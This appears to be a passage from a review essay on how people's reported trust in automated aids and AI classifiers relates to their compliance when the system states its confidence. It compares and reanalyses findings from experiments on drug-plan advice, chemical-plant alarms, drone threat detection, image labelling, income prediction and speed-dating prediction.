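Price asked 100 young adults to choose prescription drug plans. On each trial they saw a table of 15 plans and a question, such as which plan had the most gap coverage, a monthly premium under $325 and the lowest annual deductible. Only one plan met all the criteria. The aid recommended a plan, and participants had 45 seconds to agree, disagree, or "peek" at four alternatives before deciding. They then answered "How trustworthy is the automation?" on a scale from 1 to 7, before finding out whether they had chosen correctly.

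Price scored participants' behaviour from 1 to 4: disagreeing at once (1), peeking and then disagreeing (2), peeking and then agreeing (3), and agreeing at once (4). She called this score behavioural trust. It mixes compliance with checking, because a person who peeks and then agrees has followed the advice but scores lower than one who agrees at once.

Four groups of 20 saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, an evaluative category with a number, or a robot-like face. A fifth group saw no confidence level. The type of display made no significant difference to trust (p = .23) or behaviour (p = .95), although Price had expected the face and the categories to work best because they would take less effort to understand.

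Everyone completed two blocks of 30 trials. In one block, the aid's stated confidence was accurate, so its advice was right on about a quarter of the trials marked 25%, half of those marked 50% and three quarters of those marked 75%. In the other block, it was right about two thirds of the time whatever confidence it displayed. These are the averages when the stated confidence was accurate:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
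|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with a display (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.14 | 4.68 |
| Behaviour with a display (1 to 4) | 2.10 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| Behaviour without a display (1 to 4) | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.94 |

(Price also gives an overall trust average of 3.09 at 25%. That must be a mistake, because the averages for the two blocks are 3.71 and 4.10.)

With a display, participants' trust and behaviour both rose in fairly even steps. About 44% of the rise in trust came between 25% and 50%, compared with 14% in Spain's experiment. So Price's participants did not show the uneven trust that Spain's disconnect depends on.

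One likely reason is that Price's percentages were less ambiguous. She told participants that system confidence was an estimate of whether the suggestion was correct, so 25% meant that the suggestion was probably wrong. For Spain's students, 25% could mean a doubtful diagnosis or good evidence that the image was empty. If that ambiguity caused the gap in Spain's experiment, there should be no gap without it, and Price found none. However, the two experiments also differed in the task, the trust question and the rating scale, any of which could have contributed.

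### The group that saw no confidence level

Participants in every group could check a suggestion against the table, so they could notice bad advice without a confidence display. As the aid's reliability went from 25% to 75%, the behaviour score rose by 0.76 in the group without a display and by 1.05 in the groups with one. The rise without a display was roughly 70% as large, so the display does not explain all of the rise in the other groups.

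Trust ratings, however, rose by 0.97 in the groups with a display but did not differ significantly between the three levels in the group without one. That group had only 20 people, but an effect as large as in the other groups would probably still have been significant. The display seems to have changed people's reported trust in the aid more than their behavior.

The group without a display therefore had its own gap between behavior and trust. They were more likely to check or reject suggestions when the advice was poor, but they did not rate the automation as less trustworthy on those trials. The wording of the question may explain this, since a person who spots one bad suggestion can still trust "the automation" in general.

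In the block where the aid was right two thirds of the time at every level, the groups with a display still trusted it less at 25% (4.10) than at 50% (4.59) or 75% (4.62). The confidence heuristic may not explain all of the difference between 25% and 50%, because the group without a display, which saw no percentages, also gave lower ratings on the trials assigned to 25% (4.95) than on those assigned to 50% (5.28). The aid was supposed to be equally reliable on both sets of trials. The difference in this group was about two thirds as large as in the groups with a display.

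The trials must have differed in some other way. Perhaps some suggestions were easier to check, or the aid was right slightly more often at one confidence level, since two thirds of ten trials is not a whole number.

The behaviour scores point to the same problem. With a display, they were 2.64, 3.38 and 3.13 in this block. A higher score on Price's scale means more agreement or less checking, so the peak at 50% doesn't fit her suggestion that this level confused people and led them to check more. The group without a display had the same peak (2.78, 3.54 and 2.99), so the displayed 50% can't have caused it. If the trials were also unequal in the other block, the even steps in trust and behaviour there are less reliable than they look.

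The display did little to improve participants' accuracy either. When the stated confidence was accurate, participants with a display chose the right plan on about 71% of trials, and those without one did so on 69%. Price concludes that a confidence display may not be worth the effort of programming it. This conclusion applies best to advice that people can check for themselves, and Spain's students couldn't check the advice they got.

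### Alarms that people can't check

*Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment in which trust and compliance diverged more clearly than in Spain's. The 56 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where a red light warned that the contents of a container were faulty. They could click "repair" or do nothing, and had no way to check the alarm. They also had to calculate orders for chemicals at the same time.

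Each participant worked with one of five alarm systems, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They practised on 100 containers and heard a sound whenever they responded wrongly, so they could learn how reliable the alarms were. They rated their trust in the alarms after practice and after each of two 13-minute blocks. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed behaviour in the second block together with the trust ratings given just before it.

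People responded more often when the alarms were more reliable, and they responded more than 90% of the time when 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Trust followed a U shape. It was lowest when half the alarms were true, somewhat higher when fewer were true, and highest when 70% or 90% were. So as reliability rose from 10% to 50%, people responded more often but trusted the alarms less. In Spain's experiment, by contrast, both averages rose.

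Wiczorek and Manzey think the participants were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is false nine times out of ten is easy to deal with, because one can ignore it. An alarm that is false half the time leaves people guessing. Spain's students did not trust their aid least at 50%, so the two groups probably understood "trust" differently. (The comparison has its limits, since each of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants knew only one alarm system and each system had just ten to twelve users.)

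Wiczorek and Manzey's participants also came closer to maximising than Spain's students did. They responded to more than 90% of alarms that were true 70% of the time, whereas the students answered "present" on only 75% of the trials marked 75%. The students also saw an image, which may have tempted them to overrule the percentage. When alarms were less reliable, Wiczorek and Manzey's participants roughly matched their response rate to how reliable they thought the alarms were.

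Wiczorek and Manzey then tested whether trust was the link between perceived reliability and behaviour. This is called a mediation analysis. If people respond to reliable alarms because they trust them, most of the effect of perceived reliability should pass through trust. They found no mediation, and their correlations indicate how small the path through trust was. Perceived reliability correlated with response rate at .65 and with trust at .30, while trust correlated with response rate at .35. The effect of trust when perceived reliability stays the same, in standardised units, is

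$$b = \frac{0.35 - 0.30 \times 0.65}{1 - 0.30^2} \approx 0.17$$

The effect of perceived reliability on behaviour through trust is then 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05. The total effect was 0.65, so only about 8% of it went through trust.

This kind of analysis assumes straight-line relationships. Trust had a U-shaped relationship with reliability, so the analysis underestimates how strongly trust depended on reliability. But fitting a curve wouldn't make trust the explanation for how often people responded, because trust fell over the same range in which they responded more. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study by Ernesto Bustamante that used a different statistical method and found little evidence of mediation.

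### Alarms with an amber stage

Graded alarms resemble Spain's aid more closely, because they signal different levels of certainty to the same person. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared an ordinary red alarm with one that also had an amber warning for containers that were possibly faulty. They used a similar simulated plant and divided 60 participants into four groups. Two groups used each type of alarm, and one of the two could open a picture of the container to check it.

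Among people who could not check, those with the graded alarm responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, while those with the ordinary alarm responded to 67% of alarms. As in Spain's experiment, people acted according to the stated level of certainty.

But participants rated their trust in the entire system, once before and once after the main block, so the ratings don't show whether they trusted amber warnings less than red alarms. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) cites this experiment among the evidence that people trust and depend more on alerts with a higher likelihood. The experiment supports that claim about behaviour, but not about trust in each kind of alert.

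The experiment does show other gaps between trust and compliance. People trusted the graded alarm more than the ordinary one, but when they had no way to check, they responded to a smaller share of its alerts (47% against 67%) because most of its alerts were amber. They could reasonably ignore an amber warning without thinking worse of the system, since amber meant only that a fault was possible.

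The gap was even larger when people could check the alarms. They trusted both alarms more than people who couldn't check, but followed them far less often without checking. For the ordinary alarm, direct compliance was 1%, compared with 67% among people who couldn't check. Someone who inferred trust from compliance would wrongly conclude that trust had collapsed. The picture removed all uncertainty, so people had little reason to act on the alarm alone. Wiczorek and Manzey wonder whether trust in Lee and See's sense still applied without that uncertainty.

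More levels need not lead to more distinctions in behaviour. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey suggested that users of a four-stage alarm might simplify matters by responding to different stages in the same way. The students in Spain's study did something like this in their trust ratings, but not in their answers.

The wording of the levels could matter too. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* tests four-level advice for subway security staff: "danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe". The last two state the more likely outcome, as Spain recommended, instead of expressing low confidence in a threat. Asking staff to rate their trust at each level would be a good test of his proposal.

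### Different ways of stating the odds

Du and colleagues varied what people knew about an aid's accuracy and measured trust, compliance and reliance separately. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for threats in drone photographs. An automated detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Participants could believe the detector, or switch to the photographs and lose time on the joystick task.

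One group learned the detector's overall success rate. Another learned its predictive values, meaning how often its alerts were correct and how often there was no threat when it stayed silent. The third learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate, meaning how often it detected a real threat and how often it stayed silent when there was none.

These figures can differ a great deal for the same detector. The less reliable of the two detectors in the experiment gave 24 alerts in 50 trials. It caught 13 of the 15 threats, a hit rate of 87%, but only 13 of its 24 alerts, or 54%, were true. A person deciding whether to believe an alert needs the second percentage. To calculate it from the hit rate, they would also need the correct rejection rate and the base rate of threats.

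Everyone used both detectors, in separate blocks. Du and colleagues counted compliance and reliance only when people followed the detector without looking at the photographs. Each cell of the table lists the figure for the less reliable detector first, then the figure for the more reliable one.

| Information | Trust (0 to 100) | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 53, 77 | 32%, 58% | 47%, 80% |
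| Predictive values | 53, 72 | 18%, 48% | 84%, 91% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 59, 70 | 33%, 55% | 38%, 60% |

The kind of information people received had no significant effect on trust or compliance, but it clearly affected reliance (F(2,56) = 10.75, p < .001). With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values relied on its silence more than twice as often as people who knew the hit and correct rejection rates, although they trusted it no more. The predictive values showed that silence was correct 92% of the time, and people could act on this without changing their opinion of the detector.

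Participants rated their trust after every five trials, but Du and colleagues told them to base each rating on all the trials so far. The ratings therefore measure trust in the whole detector and can't be used to test for a gap between confidence levels. A single rating of 53 covered both alerts, which were true about half the time, and silences, which were nearly always right. People treated the two messages differently: compliance with alerts was 18%, while reliance on silences was 84%. Du and colleagues suggest that their one-question trust scale may have missed differences that a longer questionnaire would have picked up.

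Their standard for good reliance has the same problem as Spain's "optimal compliance". They treat 92% as the ideal reliance rate because silence was right 92% of the time, which amounts to probability matching. An operator who checked a random 8% of silences would find only about 8% of the missed threats.

### How well do trust ratings predict compliance?

Correlations across people between trust in automation and use of it are mostly modest, although *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes trust as a key determinant of use. Wiczorek and Manzey found a correlation of .35 between trust in alarms and responses to them, and Price reports the same figure from an earlier study that used her behavioural measure. A correlation of .35 is well above the average of .15 in Patton's review, though trust would still account for only about 12% of the differences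 in behaviour. The two correlations don't necessarily conflict, because with only 56 people, a correlation of .35 is compatible with a true value from about .10 to .56.

Other studies differ widely on how closely trust and reliance are linked. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators used automation they trusted and otherwise preferred manual control. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people screening X-ray images simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. In the later part of the task, trusting one adviser more than the other was not significantly related to relying on it more.

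The difference may arise because Muir and Moray's operators were deciding whether to use the automation at all, and a person's opinion of the whole system should influence that decision. A person deciding whether to believe one alert has other things to consider, such as what the alert indicates and whether they can check it. Spain's students also decided about one piece of advice at a time, but he asked them about the specific diagnosis on each trial.

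Reviews of what causes trust can't show whether other experiments find the same gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 effect sizes from 30 studies and 63 correlational effect sizes from 16 studies, but it examined how trust develops, not whether trust predicts behaviour.

Experiments that change an aid's reliability are more relevant to Spain's result because researchers can compare the same person's responses across conditions. In Du and colleagues' experiment, trust rose by 11 to 23 points and compliance by 22 to 30 percentage points when people used the more reliable detector. The higher reliability could have raised trust and compliance independently, so these results don't show that the change in trust caused the change in compliance.

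If trust has little influence on compliance, it isn't surprising that the students in Spain's experiment changed their answers evenly while their trust rose unevenly. Suppose that only 8% of the effect on behaviour passed through trust, as in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Trust would then account for about 3 points of the 39-point rise in compliance between 25% and 75% confidence. If the other 36 points were split evenly between the two steps in confidence, and the 3 followed the uneven rise in trust, compliance would rise by about 18 points and then 21, as Spain found. The match is partly luck, because the 8% comes from differences between people in another task. Equal steps of 19.5 points, with no influence from trust, would fit his results nearly as well.

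## Does the gap appear with AI systems that state their confidence?

Recent experiments with AI systems don't clearly show Spain's gap, but most of them couldn't have detected it. Participants usually rated their trust in the whole system, and a single rating can't show whether trust changed with the confidence of each answer. The most informative experiment measured belief, behaviour and trust separately. People who saw higher confidence believed the AI's answers were more accurate, but they did not report more trust in it, and they followed it only slightly more often, if at all.

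The percentages also mean something different from Spain's. An AI classifier normally gives the answer it assigns the highest probability, and reports that probability as its confidence. Its confidence therefore can't fall below 50% when there are two possible answers, or below 10% when there are ten. With ten, an answer with 25% confidence may still be the best guess available. Low confidence is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't favour one particular alternative, whereas 25% did for Spain's students. So a person who rejects an AI's low-confidence answer is declining to follow the AI.

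### Labelling images with a classifier

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked 16 engineers and scientists to label pictures of animals and vehicles with the help of two classifiers. Both were right 80% of the time, but they calculated confidence differently. One used the probability it gave its chosen label, which was often high even when the label was wrong. The other used an extra neural network trained to predict whether the label was right.

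For each picture, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. Participants saw the classifier's label and confidence only after the team had answered. They then rated their trust in the classifier.

In the first round, with eight participants, the better confidence measure cut unnecessary takeovers from about 9 to 4 in 50 pictures and uncorrected wrong labels from about 5 to 2. Reported trust was about 34% higher in that round and 52% higher in a second round with eight other participants.

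Trust and behaviour both improved, but this experiment can't test Spain's result. The percentage for each picture appeared too late to affect the decision about it, and participants were told to rate their trust over the whole session. The screen also showed their previous and average ratings.

The request for help came before the decision and works as a confidence signal with two levels. However, in the first round, the confidence level that triggered a request changed by five points whenever a participant went against the message. In the second round, the system used a prediction of the participant's trust to decide when to ask. The signal therefore depended partly on the behaviour and trust that a researcher would want to use it to explain.

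Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on one in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021). Displaying confidence did not increase trust in that earlier experiment. The 74 participants, mostly university students, worked through 160 pictures with the image classifier AlexNet. Its labels were wrong for half the pictures, and half the pictures were blurred and cropped. In one block of 40 pictures, participants saw only the label. In the other three blocks, they also saw the classifier's confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar chart of the five most likely labels.

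For each picture, participants rated the label's accuracy and their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100. They then either kept the label, which counted as compliance, or typed a replacement.

| Label and picture | Rated accuracy | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, clear | 10 | 24 | 7% |
| Wrong, blurred | 34 | 36 | 31% |
| Correct, blurred | 59 | 51 | 60% |
| Correct, clear | 92 | 72 | 87% |

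Trust and compliance changed together here, although trust covered a narrower range. This is surprising because participants were told to rate their trust over the whole experiment. The pictures came in random order, so ratings that followed this instruction would have differed little between the rows. Participants must largely have rated the label in front of them.

But the table sorts labels by whether they were right, not by the confidence displayed. The effect of confidence has to be judged by comparing the blocks with and without it, and neither trust nor compliance differed much between them. Average trust was 44.7 without confidence and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Compliance varied by only about two percentage points.

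These averages could hide a real effect, since an accurate display should raise trust in some labels and lower it in others. But if AlexNet's confidence was generally higher when its label was correct, such an effect would have widened the difference in trust and compliance between correct and wrong labels. Ingram and colleagues found no significant widening in either.

The experiment produced no evidence that stated confidence changed behaviour without changing trust. Participants could often see for themselves what was in the picture, so they may have had little use for the percentage. The published results can't establish whether the gap appears, because they don't separate high from low confidence. But the data are public, and each picture appeared with a percentage for some participants and without one for others. If the data include the percentages, researchers could check whether "25%"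 beside a label changed trust and compliance by similar amounts.

AlexNet labelled one picture of a rowboat as a speedboat, and most participants replaced the label but still gave fairly high trust ratings. This gap has an ordinary explanation, since a near miss needs correcting but can also suggest that the system is capable.

Warmsley and colleagues think the display failed to raise trust because AlexNet's probabilities were a poor guide to its accuracy. That may be true, but their experiment doesn't test it. Both their classifiers displayed confidence, so they compared good confidence information with poor, whereas Ingram and colleagues compared confidence information with none. The requests for help from Warmsley and colleagues' better classifier were also better timed, which could have raised trust even if nobody looked at the percentage.

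*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler display. The 130 participants saw sets of 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs. A green border meant the model's confidence was 80% or more, and a yellow border meant it was lower. All the mislabelled pictures had yellow borders. They showed cats and dogs for half the participants and, for the rest, animals the model had never learned to recognise, such as squirrels.

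People who saw the unfamiliar animals corrected fewer of the model's mistakes than the other group, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its performance or their willingness to rely on it. Those who saw the unfamiliar animals also gave higher ratings for how well they understood the model. The questionnaires don't show whether people trusted a label with a green border more than one with a yellow border, because participants filled them in only once, after the task.

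### Following an AI that is confident and wrong

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer effect of confidence on behaviour. They recruited 272 Americans to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Most also saw the answer of an AI model that was right 80% of the time.

Some participants saw only the model's answer, and others also learned its overall accuracy of 80%. Another group saw the model's confidence in each answer, and another saw how often it had been right about similar people. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task. Its confidence was misleadingly high for four of those eight and suitably low for the other four.

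Behzad and colleagues report how the odds of following a wrong answer differed between the groups. The table converts their figures into percentages for a 37-year-old, the average age, who got nearly eight of the ten practice cases right. The last column shows participants' estimated agreement that they had trusted the AI to provide useful suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information about the AI | Followed it when wrong with high confidence | Followed it when wrong with low confidence | Trust |
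|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84% | 62% | 55 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 70% | 68 |
| Confidence in each answer | 94% | 50% | 69 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 91% | 48% | 72 |

People who saw only the model's answers, not its confidence, still followed its high-confidence mistakes more often than its low-confidence ones, perhaps because the high-confidence mistakes were harder to spot. The difference was 22 percentage points. It doubled to 44 when people could see the confidence, which suggests that the displayed confidence influenced compliance even when it was misleading.

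Behzad and colleagues report no significant differences between the groups in their opinions of the AI. This conclusion looks doubtful for trust, because their analysis lets the effect of each kind of information depend on a participant's score. As a result, it tests the group differences only for a participant who got every case wrong.

For people with typical scores, the same analysis implies that trust was 13 to 17 points higher in the groups given extra information than in the group given only the answers. With about 55 people in each group, even the smallest difference would be nearly three times its standard error. This is a rough reconstruction from rounded figures, but it suggests that information about the AI's performance raised trust.

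Seeing the model's confidence in each case seems to have added little to people's trust. Those who saw it gave about the same trust ratings as those who knew only the model's overall accuracy (69 and 68), but they varied considerably from case to case in how readily they followed the model.

This resembles the gap Spain found, but a single rating at the end can't establish it. Someone whose trust was 90 for confident answers and 48 for doubtful ones might well give the AI 69 overall. Participants also learned their final score and bonus just before they rated the AI, so some may have rated how well the task went instead.

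### When agreement stands in for trust

Behzad and colleagues use compliance as a proxy for trust in the AI's decisions, as McGuirl and Sarter in effect did in 2006. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is an influential example of the same approach. Behzad and colleagues and Harris and colleagues both cite it as evidence that the AI's stated confidence helps people calibrate their trust.

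Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, likewise write that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found people trusted a model more when its confidence was high. But they list the study among those that measured trust by whether people agreed with the model or switched to its answer, not those that asked people to report their trust.

Agreement is the share of cases on which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements on which the person changed to the AI's answer. If someone judging 40 cases already agrees with the AI on 28 before seeing its answers, and then switches on 3 of the other 12, agreement is about 78% and switching is 25%. Agreement can overstate trust because most of it here comes from the 28 cases where the AI made no difference.

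Agreement with an AI can rise with the AI's confidence even among people who ignore it, because classifiers tend to be most confident about easy cases, which people often get right by themselves. Measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer avoids this problem, but people may switch less when they are sure of their own answer, however much they trust the AI. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of how uncertainty estimates and explanations affect reliance and trust, also discusses how self-confidence may distort results based on agreement and switching.

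Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's result is therefore best read as evidence about behaviour. It supports the compliance half of Spain's finding, because people followed the model more when it was more confident, but it can't show whether their reported trust rose in the same way.

The kind of confidence differed too. According to Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used the word for past performance, such as how many times out of ten the AI had been right in similar cases. McGuirl and Sarter, they say, used it for how closely the current case matched the system's training data. A poor match is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give the odds that the answer is right. (The definition that Price quotes from McGuirl and Sarter does concern those odds, so Cancro and colleagues may have overstated the difference.)

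### Belief, behaviour and trust measured separately

Rechkemmer and Yin measured trust and behaviour separately. They asked 1,224 people in the United States to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants read a profile and made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and then made a final prediction. After each case, they stated how likely the model was to be right, from 0 to 1.

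Each person judged 40 cases. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model's predictions in the first 20 cases and in the last 20.

About half the participants saw a model whose confidence was always between 50% and 80%, and the others saw one whose confidence was always between 80% and 100%. Rechkemmer and Yin also told some participants that the model had been 60% accurate in earlier tests and told others that it had been 90% accurate.

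The table gives the effects of higher confidence and higher stated accuracy in the first 20 cases, for participants whose model was in fact right on 11 of them. The effects are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Effect of higher confidence | Effect of higher stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model is right | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Agreement | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
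| Switching | 0.15 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| Reported trust | about 0 | 0.37 |

Higher confidence raised people's estimates of the model's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, although the midpoints of the two confidence ranges were 25 points apart. It had no detectable effect on reported trust (p = .97 in Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary results) and at most a slight effect on how often people followed the model. The overall pattern held in the last 20 cases, after participants had learned how accurate the model had been in the first 20.

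In the speed-dating experiment, participants' belief followed the confidence level, but their behaviour and reported trust hardly did. In Spain's study, the students' answers followed the percentage closely while their trust rose unevenly. The speed-dating experiment therefore doesn't support the disconnect, but the tasks differ too much for it to contradict Spain's finding either.

One difference is whether confidence changed the best answer. By themselves, participants predicted only 54% of the first 20 cases correctly. Anyone who believed the displayed confidence should therefore have followed the model almost every time, at 60% as well as at 95%. In Spain's experiment, going from 25% to 75% reversed the likelier answer. A sensible person could change their answers a great deal in his task and hardly at all in the speed-dating one. (Participants may not have known how poor their own predictions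 were, of course.)

Each participant also saw only one range of confidence. The students in Spain's study saw a mix of 25%, 50% and 75%, so a low figure stood out. Someone who only ever sees confidence of about 65% has nothing to compare it with and may take it as normal.

The trust question also has a weakness, because participants answered it after all 40 cases, when they already knew how accurate the model had been in the first 20. That knowledge may have affected how much they remembered trusting the model. But the accuracy figure they read at the start still affected their trust ratings, so the question was sensitive enough to detect at least one effect.

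Whether people's ratings rise with the system's stated confidence may therefore depend on what researchers ask. People thought a particular answer was more likely to be right when the model was more confident, but their trust in its predictions as a whole did not rise. Spain's question, "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?", falls between the two, and he suspected that some students had rated the aid in general.

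Behzad and colleagues write that the model's confidence in this experiment affected people's willingness to follow it and their self-reported trust, but Rechkemmer and Yin found no reliable effect on either.

### When trust changes more than behaviour

When an AI becomes less accurate, people's trust ratings can also fall more than their reliance on it. This happened in an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), included in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a 2026 review of six studies. In a study by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected reported trust more than actual reliance.

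In both studies, trust changed more than behaviour. In Spain's study, students answered differently when the aid stated 25% confidence than when it stated 50%, but their trust stayed almost the same. Neither of those two studies tests Spain's result, because the changes were in accuracy and risk, not in stated confidence.

How quickly trust changes may also matter. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues summarise evidence that people's trust at one moment depends heavily on their trust a moment earlier. Failures change trust more than successes do, and if the system's reliability stays constant, trust changes less as people gain experience. They recommend measuring both reported trust and behaviour, because the two may respond at different speeds.

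A person with a settled opinion of an AI can reject an answer marked 55% confident and accept the next one, marked 95%, without changing that opinion. Researchers who repeatedly ask people for their overall opinion of the system may therefore find a gap between trust and compliance simply because opinions change slowly. Ingram and colleagues asked for this kind of opinion, but their participants' ratings still varied widely from picture to picture.

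The review also covers two studies of ChatGPT, but neither can show whether the disconnect occurs. One found that trust predicted continued use but did not directly measure how people adjusted their reliance. The other discussed the risks of trusting ChatGPT too much without testing how people's behaviour changed.

Language models also often express confidence in words rather than percentages. If an answer begins "This is probably", one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 90%, so there is no single figure to compare with how often people follow the advice. Researchers could ask readers how likely they think each answer is to be right, as Rechkemmer and Yin did, and ask about trust separately.
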